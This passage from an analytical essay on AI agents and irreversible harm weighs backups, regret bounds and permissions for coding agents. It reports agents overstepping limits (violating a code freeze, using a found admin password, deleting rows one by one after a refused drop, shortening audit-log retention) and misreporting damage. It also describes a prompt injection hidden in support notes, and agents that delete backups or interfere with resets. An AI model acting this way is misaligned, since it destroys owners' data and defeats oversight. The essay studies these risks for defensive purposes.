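| Better recovery | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | $2.98 | 2% |

Improving recovery saves more in this invented example because failed recoveries fall from 50% to 1%, while deletions fall only by half. Without better recovery, the model would have to make about one seventeenth as many mistaken deletions to bring the cost down to $2.98. A company that did both would pay about $1.49 per session.

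The agent's situation isn't low-stakes, even with an expected loss of only $2.98 per session, because a single session can cost $1 million and retraining the model afterwards won't restore the table. An insurer with thousands of such customers could rely on the average, but a company with $500,000 in the bank would go under after one permanent loss. The company would have to rule out the $1 million outcome, for example by keeping a backup the agent can't reach. If recovery then always worked, ρ would be $20,000 and the expected loss would be $2 per session.

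Buhl and colleagues allow for a model that keeps making mistakes after training by adding a term to the bound, which becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ (epsilon prime) is the share of decisions the trained model gets wrong. The new term grows in proportion to T, so the average loss per decision no longer shrinks towards zero. They also assume that every error has the worst possible outcome. With ρ at $1 million and one error in 10,000 sessions, the added term is $100 per session, roughly double the expected $51. This term multiplies the largest possible loss by the error rate, so both the environment and the model matter.

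Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, define high-stakes situations as those where catastrophic outcomes are possible, so the worst failures matter more than average performance. They propose searching for examples that make a model fail and training it on them. For a coding agent, this could mean inventing many setups that mix staging and production systems in confusing ways.

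*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) explains why a falling average can mislead. Most algorithms with a guarantee on their total mistakes assume that every mistake is recoverable. Plaut and colleagues instead multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Suppose the chance of an irreparable deletion is 1/2 in the first month, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The agent keeps improving, and its average chance over 99 months is about 4% a month. But the chance of getting through two months without such a deletion is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3, and the chance of getting through all 99 is only 1 in 100.

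The choice of measure can hide a catastrophe completely. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which an agent can enter a state where nothing it does afterwards makes any difference. Some researchers compare an agent only with the best it could still do from its current state, and by that measure an agent in Hell performs perfectly. A coding agent that destroyed the only copy of a database and then worked flawlessly on an empty one would also perform perfectly by that measure. Christiano's U[t] avoids this by counting the loss at the step that caused it.

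Plaut and colleagues propose letting the agent ask a mentor for help. They prove that, in general, an agent must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. It can stay safe while asking less and less often if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Deletions can easily break the last condition. A command to delete a staging volume may differ from one to delete the production volume by a few characters in an ID, so an agent that judges similarity by the text could take the mentor's approval to delete the staging volume as approval to delete the production volume.

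### Accidental and deliberate destruction

A recovery rate measured on accidents may not apply to an agent that wants to destroy data. Suppose the company in the example keeps two backups, each with a password the agent could find. If a mistaken deletion has an independent 10% chance of destroying each backup, it destroys both 1% of the time, and the company recovers its data the other 99%. A hostile agent would look for both backups before touching the database and delete them too, so the company would never recover its data.

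If one session in 100,000 were hostile, those sessions would add $10 to the expected loss per session, more than three times the cost of all the accidents. If one of the backups could not be deleted with any credential the agent could find, the hostile sessions would add 20 cents. The environment can protect against both accidents and hostile agents, but only if the agent has no way to delete the backup. A backup that survives only by chance offers much less protection against an attack.

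*When the Assistant Deleted the Safety Net*, an article in the trade journal DRJ, also argues that a human attacker has to find a system's backups one at a time and may miss some, whereas an AI agent has unbounded knowledge of everything its permissions cover. The reported accidents don't support this, since PocketOS's agent deleted a volume it hadn't identified. But an agent that set out to list every backup could probably do so faster than a person.

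Someone who wants to destroy data can also do it through an agent that has no harmful intent. In one of Kaya and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to summarise customers' support notes. One note contained an instruction for automated assistants to delete every cancelled order and not mention it. In the four systems that use the database language SQL, models that read the note deleted orders in 35% to 48% of trials.

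### What the agent's disposition changes

Replit's agent violated a code freeze, and PocketOS's agent used a token no one had given it for the task. With the same permissions and backups, a more cautious agent would probably have deleted nothing in either case.

Kaya and colleagues observed this kind of behaviour under controlled conditions. They gave agents accounts with limited rights and left an administrator's password in a table. The agents saw the password in 106 trials and used it in 24. The model Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password, and Gemma-4-12B did so in 4 of 34. Most of the agents that used the password were trying to finish a requested change that their own account couldn't make. Two of the 24 trials ended in a permanent loss.

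A defender of the environment explanation can reply that the password was within reach, so a correct calculation of ρ would have included everything it allowed. That follows from the definition of ρ, but owners usually don't know what their agents can find. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a list of the tools named in the prompt leaves out abilities the agent gets from its environment. An owner's estimate of ρ may be good enough for an agent that uses only what she gave it but far too low for one that searches for more.

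Some agents also found another way to do what their permissions blocked. In the experiment, agents had to free disk space, and the restricted accounts on PostgreSQL and MySQL couldn't drop or empty a table. In 14 of 72 paired trials, the agent was refused and then deleted rows from the same table one statement at a time, which its account allowed. On PostgreSQL, restricted accounts lost original records in 21 of 432 trials, as many as unrestricted ones. On Valkey, where the restrictions covered the commands that had caused nearly all the damage, the number of trials that lost original records fell from 48 to zero.

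Owners can't simply keep tightening permissions, because agents need information to work well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* summarises a company's account of using agents internally for a year, in which agents with too little access made decisions with incomplete information. Tighter permissions could reduce the damage from each mistake but make mistakes more common.

### Harm that a restored database leaves in place

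Backups reduce ρ only if deletion is the worst thing an agent can do. Suppose the company from the example protects its backup so well that a deletion can cost at most $20,000, but the agent can also publish the customer table, which would cost $5 million in claims and lost business. Then ρ is $5 million, and even a perfect backup wouldn't lower it. The company would have to stop the agent from reading the table or sending data outside.

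Restoring data also doesn't undo an outage or recall messages, and it may not return the database system itself to its earlier state. When Kaya and colleagues' script created a new administrator account on MySQL or MariaDB, restoring the application's data didn't remove the account. An owner who had fixed the visible damage could have overlooked it, even though it had full privileges.

Permissions and network rules decide whether an agent can publish data or create accounts, so one can still argue that the environment determines these harms. But this makes the environment explanation much broader. It was originally about whether copies survive, which an owner can check by restoring one. To check every harmful thing an agent might do, she would need to know everything the agent can do.

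### Damage nobody notices in time

A copy is useful only if someone notices that data is missing before the retention window closes. ClickHouse, another of the nine systems, lets users restore a dropped table for only 480 seconds by default. In the illustration, if recovery works 99% of the time when someone notices the deletion in time, but people notice only 80% of deletions in time, the overall recovery rate falls to about 79%. The expected loss rises from $2.98 to about $22 per session.

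Owners may first hear about a deletion from the agent, which isn't a dependable source. Kaya and colleagues found that agents left no usable account in at least 20% of the trials where they caused damage. Most of these agents ran out of turns before writing a report, but some wrote reports that missed or denied the change. Comparing the database before and after each session would be more reliable.

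An agent can also shorten the window itself. While trying to free disk space in Apache Kafka, which stores streams of records, one agent cut the audit log's retention period from seven days to four. This happened only once in the main trials. The change destroyed nothing at first, but it would have deleted records three days earlier than their owner expected.

Christiano also assumes in his definition that people notice harm. Developers can correct a model through retraining only if they recognise its bad decisions. If nobody sees that a deletion was a mistake, the next version of the model may learn to repeat it.

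### Boundaries that an agent can cross

A low-stakes environment has to stay low-stakes even if the agent inside it tries to cause harm. Buhl and colleagues put their hypothetical research agent in an offline data centre, let it work for a fixed period such as 12 hours, export its results as a paper, and then reset the whole system. They argue that research sabotage would take some number of bad actions, Z, and that the agent's low error rate keeps it from reaching Z before the reset.

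This argument depends on the model as well as its surroundings, because training must first make errors rare. It also depends on the reset, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system might interfere with it. For a company using coding agents, the equivalent would be an agent that gets into the separate account holding the backups. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests.

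For such an agent, ρ depends partly on its abilities. A strong model may be able to get into a locked account that a weak one couldn't, even if nobody changes a setting. The owner would then have to reassess the stakes for each new model, including whether it would try to get through the lock. Buhl and colleagues expect the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. If it fails, developers can't rely on correcting mistakes after deployment, and need evidence beforehand that the model won't behave differently once it is in use.

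### Many small decisions

Christiano cautions that AI can cause huge trouble even when every decision is low-stakes. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. No single step would be a disaster, but conditions could still deteriorate gradually if people couldn't understand what the AI was doing.

Suppose an agent maintains a company's customer records and makes 1,000 small corrections a day. It merges two people with the same name, fills in a missing date with a guess, or removes an address that looks like a duplicate. A clerk could reverse any of these in a minute, so ρ is tiny. If she can't tell the good corrections from the bad ones, she approves nearly all of them, and any retraining on her approvals rewards the agent for guessing.

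After a year the agent has made 365,000 changes, and the company can no longer rely on its records. Its backups all still restore, but the recent ones contain the same errors, and restoring the last clean copy would also discard a year of real orders.
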